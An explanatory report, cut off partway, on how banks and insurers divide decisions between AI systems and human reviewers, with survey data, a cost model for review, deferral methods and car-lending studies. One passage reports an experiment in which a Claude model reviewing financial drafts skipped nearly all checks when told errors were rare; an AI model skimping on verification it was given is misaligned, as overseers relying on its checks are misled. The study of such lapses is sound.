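# Human review and full automation of AI decisions in banking and insurance, and what happens when the AI is wrong

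## AI decisions, their errors and the degrees of human oversight

An AI decision in banking or insurance is a decision about a customer or transaction that a statistical or machine-learning system makes or recommends, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, or release or hold a payment. A person may check the output before it takes effect, or it may take effect without anyone reviewing the individual case, sometimes giving the customer an answer within seconds.

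Errors occur with or without human review. A model may misjudge a borrower, and a reviewer may miss the mistake or change a correct output into a wrong one. The degree of human oversight influences how many customers an error affects before someone notices it, and whether the institution can still correct it.

### A loan application and an insurance claim

Suppose a self-employed electrician asks a bank for a three-year loan of £10,000. The bank collects data from the application form, recent account statements and a credit bureau, a company that records how people have repaid earlier debts. An employee may already step in at this stage to ask for a missing tax return or correct an income figure that the software misread.

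A model then turns the data into a score, typically the estimated probability that the borrower will default. According to *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026), developers train such models on past applications with known outcomes, adjusting the model's internal parameters until its outputs match what happened.

Suppose the electrician's score is a 7% chance of default. The bank still needs a rule, written by people, for acting on that score. This bank automatically approves loans when the score is below 5%. At 5% or above, the system recommends refusal and passes the file to a loan officer. The officer phones the electrician and learns that a four-month gap in income followed a broken wrist, and that work has since picked up. This is soft information, meaning knowledge about a customer that is hard to put into data fields. The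 officer approves the loan. A reviewer's decision that differs from the AI's recommendation, as this one does, is called an override.

People can still step in after the decision. A senior colleague may have to sign before the money leaves the bank. If the officer had refused, the electrician could have asked for a review. Collections staff can also agree a new schedule if repayments later stop.

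An insurance claim follows a similar path. After a pipe bursts, a policyholder sends photographs of the ruined kitchen and a plumber's invoice. Software extracts the figures, compares the damage with the terms of the policy, estimates the repair cost and computes a fraud score. A claims handler may correct a misread invoice at this stage or send an adjuster to inspect the kitchen. The insurer might then pay small claims with low fraud scores at once and route the rest to a handler, who pays, refuses or calls in an investigator. If the claim is refused, the policyholder can appeal, and another person reviews the decision.

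The loan score is a forecast, so nobody can check it on the day of the decision. The insurance claim for kitchen damage concerns something that has already happened, so a reviewer with enough time can often establish the truth by inspecting the kitchen.

### Four arrangements

Banks and insurers can involve a person in AI decisions in four ways, which can be distinguished in practice by what happens to a case if the person does nothing.

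| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides with AI advice | Studies the case, with the AI's output as one piece of evidence | There is no decision |
| A person approves the AI's output | Confirms or overrides a recommendation | The output has no effect |
| A person monitors an AI that acts | Watches alerts, totals or samples, and can stop or reverse the AI's actions | The output stands |
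| No person takes part | Writes the rules beforehand and may hear of a case if the customer complains | The output stands |

Both arrangements in which a person must decide or approve are usually called human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it. Under full automation, no person is involved in the individual case. One institution often uses several arrangements for the same product. The bank above fully automates its approvals below 5% and keeps a human in the loop for refusals. A loan officer's approval counts as human in the loop, but the law may not regard it as a human decision.

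Deciding with an AI's advice is different work from approving its output, though the two can look identical on an organisation chart. A person deciding with advice starts from the case, while an approver starts from an answer, often with a queue of others waiting. This encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even where it is more reliable than one's own judgment. A loan officer prone to automation bias would have let the electrician's refusal through, while one prone to algorithm aversion might approve every applicant with a good story, including those the model had correctly marked as likely to default.

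Reviewers also need something to check the output against. A handler who sees a fraud score of 83 with no reasons can do little except agree with it or investigate from scratch. Explainability methods estimate what drove a model's output. When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked firms about these methods, half of the 340 that answered used them, and the rest did not or were unsure. Bénédicte Nolens and Jack Lee of the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, writing in the same volume, present such tools as a way to make human oversight "meaningful, rather than perfunctory".

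### How much institutions automate today

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms, of which 203 were fintechs (technology-led financial companies) and 149 traditional institutions. AI had reached at least the pilot stage at 81% of them. The share was 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk and underwriting. Only 82 firms reported AI in claims management, compared with 183 in credit, but many of the firms surveyed do not sell insurance. Fraud detection was one of the few uses with a relatively high rate of full deployment. Most others, including credit, were still mainly in pilots or development.

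Adoption figures do not show who makes the final decision. On that question, Cambridge researchers put the share of risk and compliance applications with autonomous systems in production at 17%. This category includes fraud detection, credit underwriting and claims management. The figure is self-reported and comes from a voluntary survey with a relatively high share of smaller institutions.

British regulators have asked about autonomy more directly. On 26 October 2026, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, published the fourth edition of their joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI. The share was 75% in the 2024 edition and 58% in 2022, but the regulators caution that the respondents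 and the scope changed between editions.

The 105 firms that completed the full survey also answered questions about AI agents, systems that carry out a task of many steps with little or no instruction between steps. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

- 80% used agents for decision support, which leaves the decision with a person.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
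- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents with broad autonomy and limited human involvement in real time.

Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

This does not show that people still make nearly all the decisions. A bank could report no autonomous agents and still apply a scoring model to every loan application, because a model that refuses every applicant above a fixed cut-off need not be an agent. The 2024 edition came closer to measuring automated decisions, because it covered AI use cases of every type. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous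 decisions, and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. The 2% in 2026 is a share of firms with a particular kind of agent, so the two figures do not show that autonomy stood still. Neither figure measures the number of decisions, since a single use case may be an internal tool that ten people consult or a model that processes a million card payments a day.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

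An AI decision can be wrong in two ways. It can approve something that should have been refused (a wrongful approval), such as a loan that defaults, a fraudulent insurance claim or a fraudulent transfer. It can also refuse something that should have been approved (a wrongful refusal), such as a loan to a sound borrower, a valid claim or a genuine transfer.

When a lender wrongly approves a £10,000 business loan, it bears most of the direct cost, because it loses whatever it cannot recover. The borrower is left with a debt they cannot afford and a damaged credit record. If the lender wrongly refuses the loan, it loses only the profit it would have made, perhaps several hundred pounds. The applicant may lose far more, for instance by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate or by going without a van the business needed.

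An insurer that pays a fraudulent claim bears the loss at first, though other policyholders may later share it through higher premiums. If it refuses a valid claim, it keeps money it owed, and the policyholder bears the whole cost unless an appeal, a regulator or a court reverses the refusal. Insurers therefore have less commercial reason to look for wrongful refusals than lenders, who lose business when they turn away good borrowers. An insurer's main reason is the fear of complaints, penalties and lost customers.

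Even a lender that looks for its wrongful refusals will have trouble finding them, because it cannot observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the bank approves 700, and 35 of those default. The bank can identify the 35 wrongful approvals, but its records would be the same whether 50 or 250 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid.

This gap carries over into the next model, because models are trained on past cases with known outcomes and refused applicants have none. If the old model overestimated the risk of lending to electricians with irregular income, the new training data will contain few who borrowed and repaid, and so little evidence of the error. Lenders can partly correct this by approving a small random sample of the applicants they would otherwise refuse, which leads to some extra defaults, or by using credit bureau records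 to see how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. The second method leaves out everyone who found no other lender.

The people most exposed to AI errors are probably those about whom institutions hold the least data. In the Cambridge volume, Arisha Salman and Camila Quevedo-Vega of CGAP, a financial inclusion organisation, argue that data on women, informal workers and very small businesses is often thin or fragmented, and that models built on it reproduce the gaps on a larger scale.

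Wrongly refused claims are easier to trace, since the policyholder knows about the refusal and may hold the evidence. But the insurer hears only from those who appeal, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful refusals. Banks learn of wrongly blocked payments fastest, often when the customer calls from a shop.

### Why the same error can have different consequences

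Two AI systems with the same error rate may do very different amounts of harm, depending on how large each loss is, how many cases are affected, how long the error goes undetected, whether anyone can undo it, and who pays.

The number of cases affected depends largely on whether the errors have a common cause. A shared fault is one defect that produces the same error in many cases. Suppose a software update causes the bank's system to ignore income from card sales, which wrongly lowers the recorded income of 2% of applicants. With 500 applications a day, ten people a day receive a worse score than they should, or 900 people after 90 days. A tired loan officer who misreads a statement makes one error, and the next officer will probably not make the same one. People can share faults too, through a bad manual or a common prejudice, but software repeats a defect every time until someone changes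 it.

The same fault can also affect several institutions. DIGIT reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material. If several lenders buy the same scoring model, an applicant wrongly refused by one may be wrongly refused by the others too.

The longer an error goes undetected, the more people it affects, at a rate of ten more each day in the example. Human review can shorten that time if officers notice that electricians keep arriving with implausibly low incomes, but it may not help if each officer sees only one such case a week and trusts the figure. Without case-by-case review, the institution depends on monitoring. In the British survey, 94% of full respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic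 system reviews. About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey did not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination, although such monitoring is one of the few ways to find a fault that affects a particular group. The Cambridge researchers also suggest that automation makes errors harder to detect and may help them spread faster, but they infer this from respondents' concerns and did not measure it.

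Some errors are easy to reverse. A bank can release a blocked payment in minutes, and most customers will only have been inconvenienced, but it cannot simply recall a loan that the borrower has spent. If it wrongly refuses a mortgage and offers the money three months later, the seller may already have found another buyer. Reversal also requires staff who can do the work by hand. In the Cambridge survey, 55% of firms and 42% of regulators named as a leading risk the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting", in which an organisation automates a process and then loses the ability to carry it out manually in a crisis.

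Who pays for an AI error influences whether an institution looks for it, and regulators and firms disagree on who should pay. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators but only 18% of firms said the regulated financial institution should bear primary accountability for harm from AI. The most common answer among firms, at 35%, was that it should depend on the case. A wrongly refused customer would then find out only afterwards whether the bank, its software supplier or nobody would cover the loss.

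## A calculation for deciding when a person should review

A human reviewer can prevent some of these losses before anyone has to argue over who pays. But review costs money and keeps the customer waiting, and reviewers also change some correct outputs into wrong ones. An institution can weigh these effects using six quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong.
- L is the loss if the error stands.
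- d is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects.
- f is the false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that a reviewer changes into wrong ones.
- M is the loss from a false override.
- k is the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected loss on a case is p × L. With review, the institution spends k on every case, still loses p × (1 − d) × L on the errors that the reviewer misses, and loses another (1 − p) × f × M on false overrides. Review pays when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

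p × d × L > k + (1 − p) × f × M

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the loss the reviewer causes.

The catch rate covers only the cases that the AI got wrong, so it can be much lower than the reviewer's general accuracy. A loan officer who judges 95% of applications correctly may still catch few of the AI's errors if the forged payslips that mislead the software also mislead the officer. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes such correlated errors as the most dangerous failures in human-AI systems and gives uncritical acceptance of wrong outputs as the main example.

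### An example with 100,000 decisions

Suppose a bank's AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Each mistake costs £2,000, whether the AI or a reviewer makes it. Reviewers catch 60% of the AI's errors but change 1% of its correct decisions to wrong ones, and each review costs £10.

Without review, the bank has 2,000 errors and loses £4 million. If reviewers check every case, they correct 1,200 errors and save £2.4 million. They also wrongly change 980 of the 98,000 correct outputs, which costs £1.96 million, and their work costs another £1 million. The bank ends up £560,000 worse off than without review, or £5.60 a case. Full review reduces wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,780, but the reviewers' work costs about £4,500 for each of the 220 mistakes avoided.

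Now suppose the bank can rank cases by risk, and 12% of the AI's outputs are wrong in the riskiest tenth. If reviewers check only those 10,000 cases, they correct 720 errors, change 88 correct outputs to wrong ones and cost £100,000. The bank gains £116.40 per reviewed case, or £1.16 million in total. It is left with 1,368 wrong decisions, fewer than if reviewers had checked everything. In the other 90,000 cases, they would have corrected 480 of the AI's 800 errors but introduced 892 new ones.

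The answer depends heavily on L and d. The table shows the average gain or loss per reviewed case for different values of L and d, with the other figures unchanged, including M at £2,000.

| Loss if the error stands (L) | Catch rate (d) | Reviewing every case | Reviewing the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 0.3 | −£26.60 | −£9.60 |
| £500 | 0.6 | −£23.60 | +£8.40 |
| £500 | 0.9 | −£20.60 | +£26.40 |
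| £2,000 | 0.3 | −£17.60 | +£44.40 |
| £2,000 | 0.6 | −£5.60 | +£116.40 |
| £2,000 | 0.9 | +£6.40 | +£188.40 |
| £5,000 | 0.3 | +£0.40 | +£152.40 |
| £5,000 | 0.6 | +£30.40 | +£332.40 |
| £5,000 | 0.9 | +£60.40 | +£512.40 |

With L at £2,000, reviewing every case saves more than it costs once reviewers catch more than 74% of errors. In the riskiest tenth, they need to catch only 11.5%. The false override rate matters just as much for full review, which would roughly break even if that rate fell from 1% to 0.7%. Most banks would struggle to measure a difference that small, so a bank in this position can't really know whether reviewing everything helps. The case for reviewing the riskiest tenth is much less sensitive to such measurement errors.

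### Choosing the cases that go to a person

The idea of withholding uncertain decisions is much older than today's AI. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an item. Declining more often reduces errors but leaves more items for someone else to handle. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes Chow's model as one that assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining, so the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty.

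In the notation above, that means sending a case to a person when p × L is greater than k. This is the review rule for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never spoils a correct output. In the bank's example, a perfect reviewer would be worth £10 on any case with more than a 0.5% chance of error. With the bank's actual reviewers, who are imperfect, the threshold is about 2.5%. If the bank used the lower figure, it would pay people to review thousands of cases on which they did more harm than good.

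Later methods take the reviewer's ability into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing "learning to defer", in which developers include the human expert's decisions in the measure of error that the system learns to minimise. The system then passes a case to the expert when the expert is likely to do better. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) explains that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to defer, and that the labels should be "ambiguous in a way that favors the expert".

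The electrician with the broken wrist is a good case to defer to a loan officer, because a phone call can explain the gap in income. Another applicant might have a complete file and a steady salary from an employer that may not survive the year. The model is uncertain about both applicants, but the loan officer can't find out whether the second one will keep the job. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about consumer credit, where a person who is handed an uncertain forecast has no more information about the future than the model does.

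Two almost equally accurate AI systems can therefore need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes evaluating an AI agent together with its human reviewers and reporting reliability alongside the cost of oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison that used this method on two systems whose accuracy without review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system's confidence was probably a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

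The main danger of selecting cases by uncertainty is that a model can be confident and wrong. If the software does not detect the forged payslip, it gives the application a low risk score and no one reviews it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the model's probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

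The problem is worst when the costly cases are rare. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, studied it on 15 public datasets, including credit defaults and card fraud. They used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels guaranteed to contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. If the set contains exactly one label, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person decides.

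A system can meet that 90% target while being right in 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. In the fraud dataset, only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent, so a system could miss nearly all of them and still look reliable overall. When the researchers applied the guarantee separately to each class, the share of rare cases whose set contained the true label rose by 61.7 percentage points on average.

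Singh and colleagues also calculate a maximum price per review by dividing the loss that review avoids by the number of cases sent to a person. For the riskiest tenth of the bank's cases, the maximum is £240 if reviewers make no mistakes, and £126.40 if they miss some errors and wrongly override some correct decisions.

Choosing cases for review by the model's uncertainty also affects some groups more than others, because a model tends to be less certain about people on whom the lender has little data. Sargeant and colleagues point out that, of two applicants equally likely to repay, one may then get an answer in seconds while the other has to wait and depends on the judgment of whichever loan officer gets the file. A model can also be well calibrated on average, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, but badly calibrated for a particular group. The bank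 may then review too many or too few of that group's applications.

### Whether to show the reviewer the AI's answer

Once a case goes to a person, the institution can show them the AI's answer or withhold it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether more information helps, as it should in theory. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, then compared the assessments with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

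The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved noticeably towards the AI's. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' assessments by about 4%.

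Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. A loan officer could easily make the second mistake by treating a poor credit score and a patchy bank statement as two separate warnings, when the statement caused the poor score. After weighing the harm from errors against the radiologists' time, the researchers concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI assistance.

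The AI in that experiment was an older system that read only images, so the exact split between people and machines won't carry over to lending. But *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar result in a very different task. It asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The participants got 73.5% right, against 73.3% for the AI alone. When the AI put the chances at 50-50, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than chance. When the AI was confident, they did worse than if they had followed it.

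The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of other arrangements. They predicted 75.1% accuracy if the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people who could see its estimate decided the rest. They predicted 74.8% if those people could not see the estimate, so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases well between the AI and people. A second experiment tested five arrangements, and the accuracy of each was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

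If a person has to make every decision, however, the institution should probably show them the AI's answer. The predicted accuracy of people working without the AI was only 67.3%.

A better AI leaves a smaller share of the work for people. When the researchers repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement sent people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and it was barely more accurate than full automation. A loan officer who can phone the applicant may remain useful for longer than a fact-checker, who has little private knowledge to contribute.

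There is also a legal argument for showing uncertain predictions. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that displaying them beside a warning is easier to defend under British equality law than withholding them, because every applicant's file then contains the same kind of information. They concede that it's unclear whether the warning leads to better decisions. The radiology results give some reason to doubt that it does, since uncertain predictions were the ones that did harm.

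### Why the catch rate is not fixed

The worked example used a catch rate of 0.6 whatever the AI's accuracy, but in practice reviewers may pay less attention as the AI improves. In an early experiment on this, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates by mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could check their choices against real test scores. Some recruiters had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had a near-perfect AI or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

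The recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They also did better on a score that combined the correctness of each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Dell'Acqua concluded that people who trust a good AI put in less effort, and that a worse AI can therefore lead to better decisions overall.

The evidence that recruiters put in less effort is stronger than the evidence that they made worse decisions. The difference between the two groups' confidence-weighted scores barely reached statistical significance, and the difference in their share of correct decisions was well within what chance would produce. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, and doubts that the accuracy result would replicate.

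Collins also notes that the better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted all its advice. Their overrides lowered accuracy to 74.4%, so they must have reversed at least 12% of its correct recommendations, and more if they also corrected any of its errors. That is at least twelve times the false override rate in the bank's example.

Other experiments also found many false overrides. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with members of the public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants replaced recommendations they knew were 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. None of the participants in these experiments were loan officers. A lender can compare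 its loan officers' overrides with later repayments.

The fact-checking experiment is a more direct challenge to Dell'Acqua's conclusion. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was at 50-50, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this drop in effort was too small to cancel the benefit of more precise AI information. A bank should expect its staff to check less when the AI is better, and measure how much less, rather than choose a worse model to keep them attentive.

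Even attentive reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, they missed more than half of them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that as an AI model improves, its remaining errors become rarer and harder for reviewers to spot. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon that found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

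Suppose the bank improves its model and halves the error rate in the riskiest tenth of cases, from 12% to 6%. If reviewers still catch 60% of errors, the bank gains £43.20 per case reviewed. If they relax and catch only 20%, it loses £4.80 per case. A bank that still used the old catch rate in its calculation would then keep paying for reviews that cost more than they saved.

AI reviewers may have the same weakness. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had one Claude model check financial drafts written by another, and counted how many figures the reviewer looked up. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true share was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, out of a possible nine. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either every line or none. The switch from none to all came somewhere between a stated error rate of 2% and 5%, so a small change in the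 error rate a reviewer expects could take the catch rate from very high to zero. The experiment involved no human reviewers, who may cut back more gradually.

In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on a case delays more of the others when the queue is long, so reviewers let medium-risk cases through unchecked and check the rest less thoroughly. A bank that sends more cases to the same staff may therefore lower d for all of them. Reviewers also tire, gain experience and leave. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the learning-to-defer method to experts whose reliability changes over time. It compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's current chance instead of a fixed average.

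Catch rates also differ between people. Martin (2026) reanalysed the data on the same 227 radiologists and found that AI helped them most when they were less accurate to begin with, and when their confidence better matched their accuracy. A bank that measures d only on its best reviewers will probably misjudge how the others work with the AI.

### Losses missing from the calculation

The rule treats every case separately, so it understates the damage from faults that affect many cases at once. For example, two AI systems might each make 100,000 decisions a year. The first makes 2,000 unrelated errors every year. The second makes no errors in most years but has a 2% chance each year of a fault that makes every decision wrong. Both have an average error rate of 2% and an expected loss of £4 million a year, but the second could lose £200 million in a single year, which might cause a bank to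 fail even if it could absorb £4 million every year.

The rule can also undervalue a reviewer who recognises a fault affecting many cases. Suppose the software update that lowers the recorded income of ten applicants a day causes errors costing £2,000 each. An officer who reports the fault on day 5, instead of leaving it to run until day 90, prevents 850 further errors, worth £1.7 million, but the calculation counts only the £2,000 saved on one file. An officer who corrects that file without reporting the fault does save only £2,000, so a bank needs to make it easy for reviewers to report a pattern. Wells Fargo's mortgage software repeated an undetected error for years.

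Some harms have no sensible price. A patient who goes without treatment because an insurer wrongly refused to pay may never recover, whatever compensation follows. An institution can put a very high L into the formula, but the result then depends almost entirely on the number chosen. The institution may do better to decide in advance that a person must always review certain refusals, and to use the calculation only to compare ways of organising the review. The catch rate still matters, because if reviewers catch one error in ten, nine in ten of the wrongly refused patients are still refused.

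The result also depends on whose losses the institution counts. When a reviewer checks a refusal, L is usually the cost of a wrongful refusal and M the cost of a wrongful approval. When the reviewer checks an approval, the two are swapped. Suppose a default on the £10,000 loan costs the bank £6,000 after recoveries, and turning away a good borrower costs it £500 in profit. For the riskiest tenth, with the same reviewers as before, checking an approval gains the bank £417.60 on average, and checking a refusal loses it £26.80. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore review approvals and automate refusals.

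Review becomes worthwhile when the calculation counts the applicant's loss as well as the bank's. If a wrongly refused borrower pays £1,000 more for a loan elsewhere, L for a refusal rises to £1,500, and review gains £45.20 a case. A full count would also include the harm to people who receive loans that they can't repay, but that harm would have to exceed about £5,100 per borrower to cancel the gain. The bank itself still loses money on the review, so it has little financial reason to pay for it unless a regulator, a court or the threat of losing customers makes it bear some of the applicant's loss.

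### Checking a random sample

An institution can also automate a decision and have a person check a random sample of cases afterwards. This does little for the individual customer, but it is a low-effort way to look for faults that affect many cases, including those that make the AI confident when it is wrong.

Suppose a fault affects 1% of cases. The chance that 300 random cases are all unaffected is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected case. If the checker recognises every error, the bank has that same chance of finding the fault for £3,000, compared with £1 million for reviewing all 100,000 cases.

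With a catch rate of 0.6, each sampled case has a 0.6% chance of revealing the fault, and the chance of finding it falls to 84%. The bank would need to check about 500 cases to get back to 95%. It could also repeat the sample every month, since the chance of missing the same fault twice is under 3%.

This arithmetic assumes that the checker has an independent 60% chance of noticing the error in each affected case. That may be too optimistic when the same fault affects every case. If the software shows a wrong but plausible income figure and the checker never opens the original document, the checker will miss the error in all 300 cases. Sample checks work best when the checker starts from the original evidence and reaches a decision before seeing the AI's decision. They also work better for insurance claims than for recent loans, whose outcome is not yet known.

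Random samples often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in a thousand, a random sample of 300 cases has only a 26% chance of including it. Sampling particular groups can help a great deal, though it is hard to know which groups to sample. Suppose a fault affects a fifth of self-employed applicants, who make up 5% of all applicants. It affects only 1% of cases overall, but a checker who recognises it needs only 14 files from self-employed applicants for a 95% chance of finding it.

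A simulation of an American food assistance programme suggests that sampling and review of the riskiest cases complement each other. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modelled how many jurisdictions could bring their payment errors down to a target. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in cases the AI hasn't flagged, raised the number to 25.

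A random sample also gives the bank an estimate of p that doesn't depend on the AI's confidence. To estimate d and f, the bank can slip cases with known answers into the review queue and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they change. The bank has to repeat this test because both rates can shift when the model, the workload or the staff change.

When a sample reveals a fault, the bank still has to find the other customers the fault harmed. If a fault affects 1% of the 100,000 decisions made in a year, it harms 1,000 customers, and a sample of 300 would include three of those customers on average.

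## Car loans decided by people and by machines, before and during the pandemic

The calculation above treats the AI's error rate as fixed, but an unchanged model can become less accurate when new borrowers stop behaving like those in its training data. American car lending shows how much this can matter. The COVID-19 pandemic tested both the software that lenders there have used and their underwriters, the employees who decide whether to grant a loan and on what terms.

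### An experiment with two million applications

In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that could make lending decisions without a person. The lender kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to the software or a person with equal probability. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines* (2021). About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states led to 140,000 loans.

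The experiment is valuable because it assigned applications to people or software at random. Lenders normally let software handle the cleanest applications and send the doubtful ones to people, so a simple comparison of default rates makes the software look better than it is. Random assignment should have made the two groups of applicants alike on average.

The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. About 219 of every 1,000 of the software's loans defaulted, compared with 235 of the underwriters'. The borrowers were risky and paid around 19% interest on average. The software charged them 0.44 percentage points more than the underwriters did, so part of the extra profit came from higher interest rates rather than better judgment.

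The software was simple by today's standards. According to Jansen and colleagues, it put each applicant's details into an equation the lender had estimated from past loans. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into tiers and set one interest rate per tier, so someone who barely qualified for a tier paid the same rate as someone well inside it. Some of the software's advantage may therefore be due to crude guidelines rather than the limits of human judgment.

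### Where the underwriters fell behind

The 2025 journal version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. On risky and complex loans, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the software's stayed fairly stable. In the 2021 version, the software's profit advantage was 4.1 percentage points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest.

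This is surprising, because soft information should be most useful in a complicated case. People may struggle to weigh many risk factors at once. The underwriters' interests may also have differed from the lender's. Dealers let several lenders compete for the same loan, and this lender required a special exception and a higher interest rate when a risky borrower wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. An underwriter who kept the loan just under 125% could offer a lower rate and was more likely to win the loan.

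The underwriters did approve an unusually large number of loans just below that limit, and those loans performed poorly. The software's loans in the same range were 8 percentage points less likely to default within 36 months, and their profit advantage was 7.5 points instead of the usual 2.7. Indarte (2021), discussing *Rise of the Machines*, notes that the lender paid underwriters an average of about $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed.

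Indarte also asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate. If they are, the underwriters' poor results on them may be another effect of incentives and little evidence of their ability. This matters to a lender because it can change how it pays its underwriters without replacing them.

The experiment provides little evidence about wrongful refusals, because the data cover only the loans that the lender made. The profit estimates seem more reliable. Borrowers were still repaying about 58,000 of the loans when the study ended, so the researchers had to estimate the final profit on those. However, the software's advantage was almost the same among completed loans, at 2.8 percentage points.

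The comparison is also between software alone and people alone, so it doesn't measure how often people who see the algorithm's advice catch its errors or wrongly overrule it. It covers one lender in years without a serious economic shock.

### Loans just above and below a credit-score threshold

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examines what happened to car lending when the pandemic hit. US rules require companies that sell bonds backed by car loans to publish data on every loan, including whether software or an underwriter approved it. Khoei used these data for about 4.5 million new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Software had approved 84% of them, but the share varied widely by lender. Capital One and Ford Credit relied almost entirely on software, while underwriters at Nissan's finance company approved more than half of its loans.

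At lenders that use both software and underwriters, the underwriters get the applications that the software neither approves nor rejects, and they don't see everything behind its assessment. Because applications weren't assigned to software or underwriters at random, Khoei looked for credit scores at which the chance of automated approval jumped, and found three: 720 at Nissan, and 660 and 700 at Volkswagen's finance company. A Nissan borrower with a score of 721 is almost the same risk as one with 719, but software is more likely to approve the first borrower's loan.

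Khoei estimated the effect of automation on defaults using about 180,000 loans within 20 points of a threshold, and compared the effect before and after the pandemic began. For example, if crossing a threshold raises the share of automated loans by 10 percentage points and the default rate by 0.5 percentage points, and nothing else changes there, the extra automation must have caused the extra defaults. Since only 10 loans in 100 switched to automated decisions, automation raised the default risk of those loans by 5 percentage points on average.

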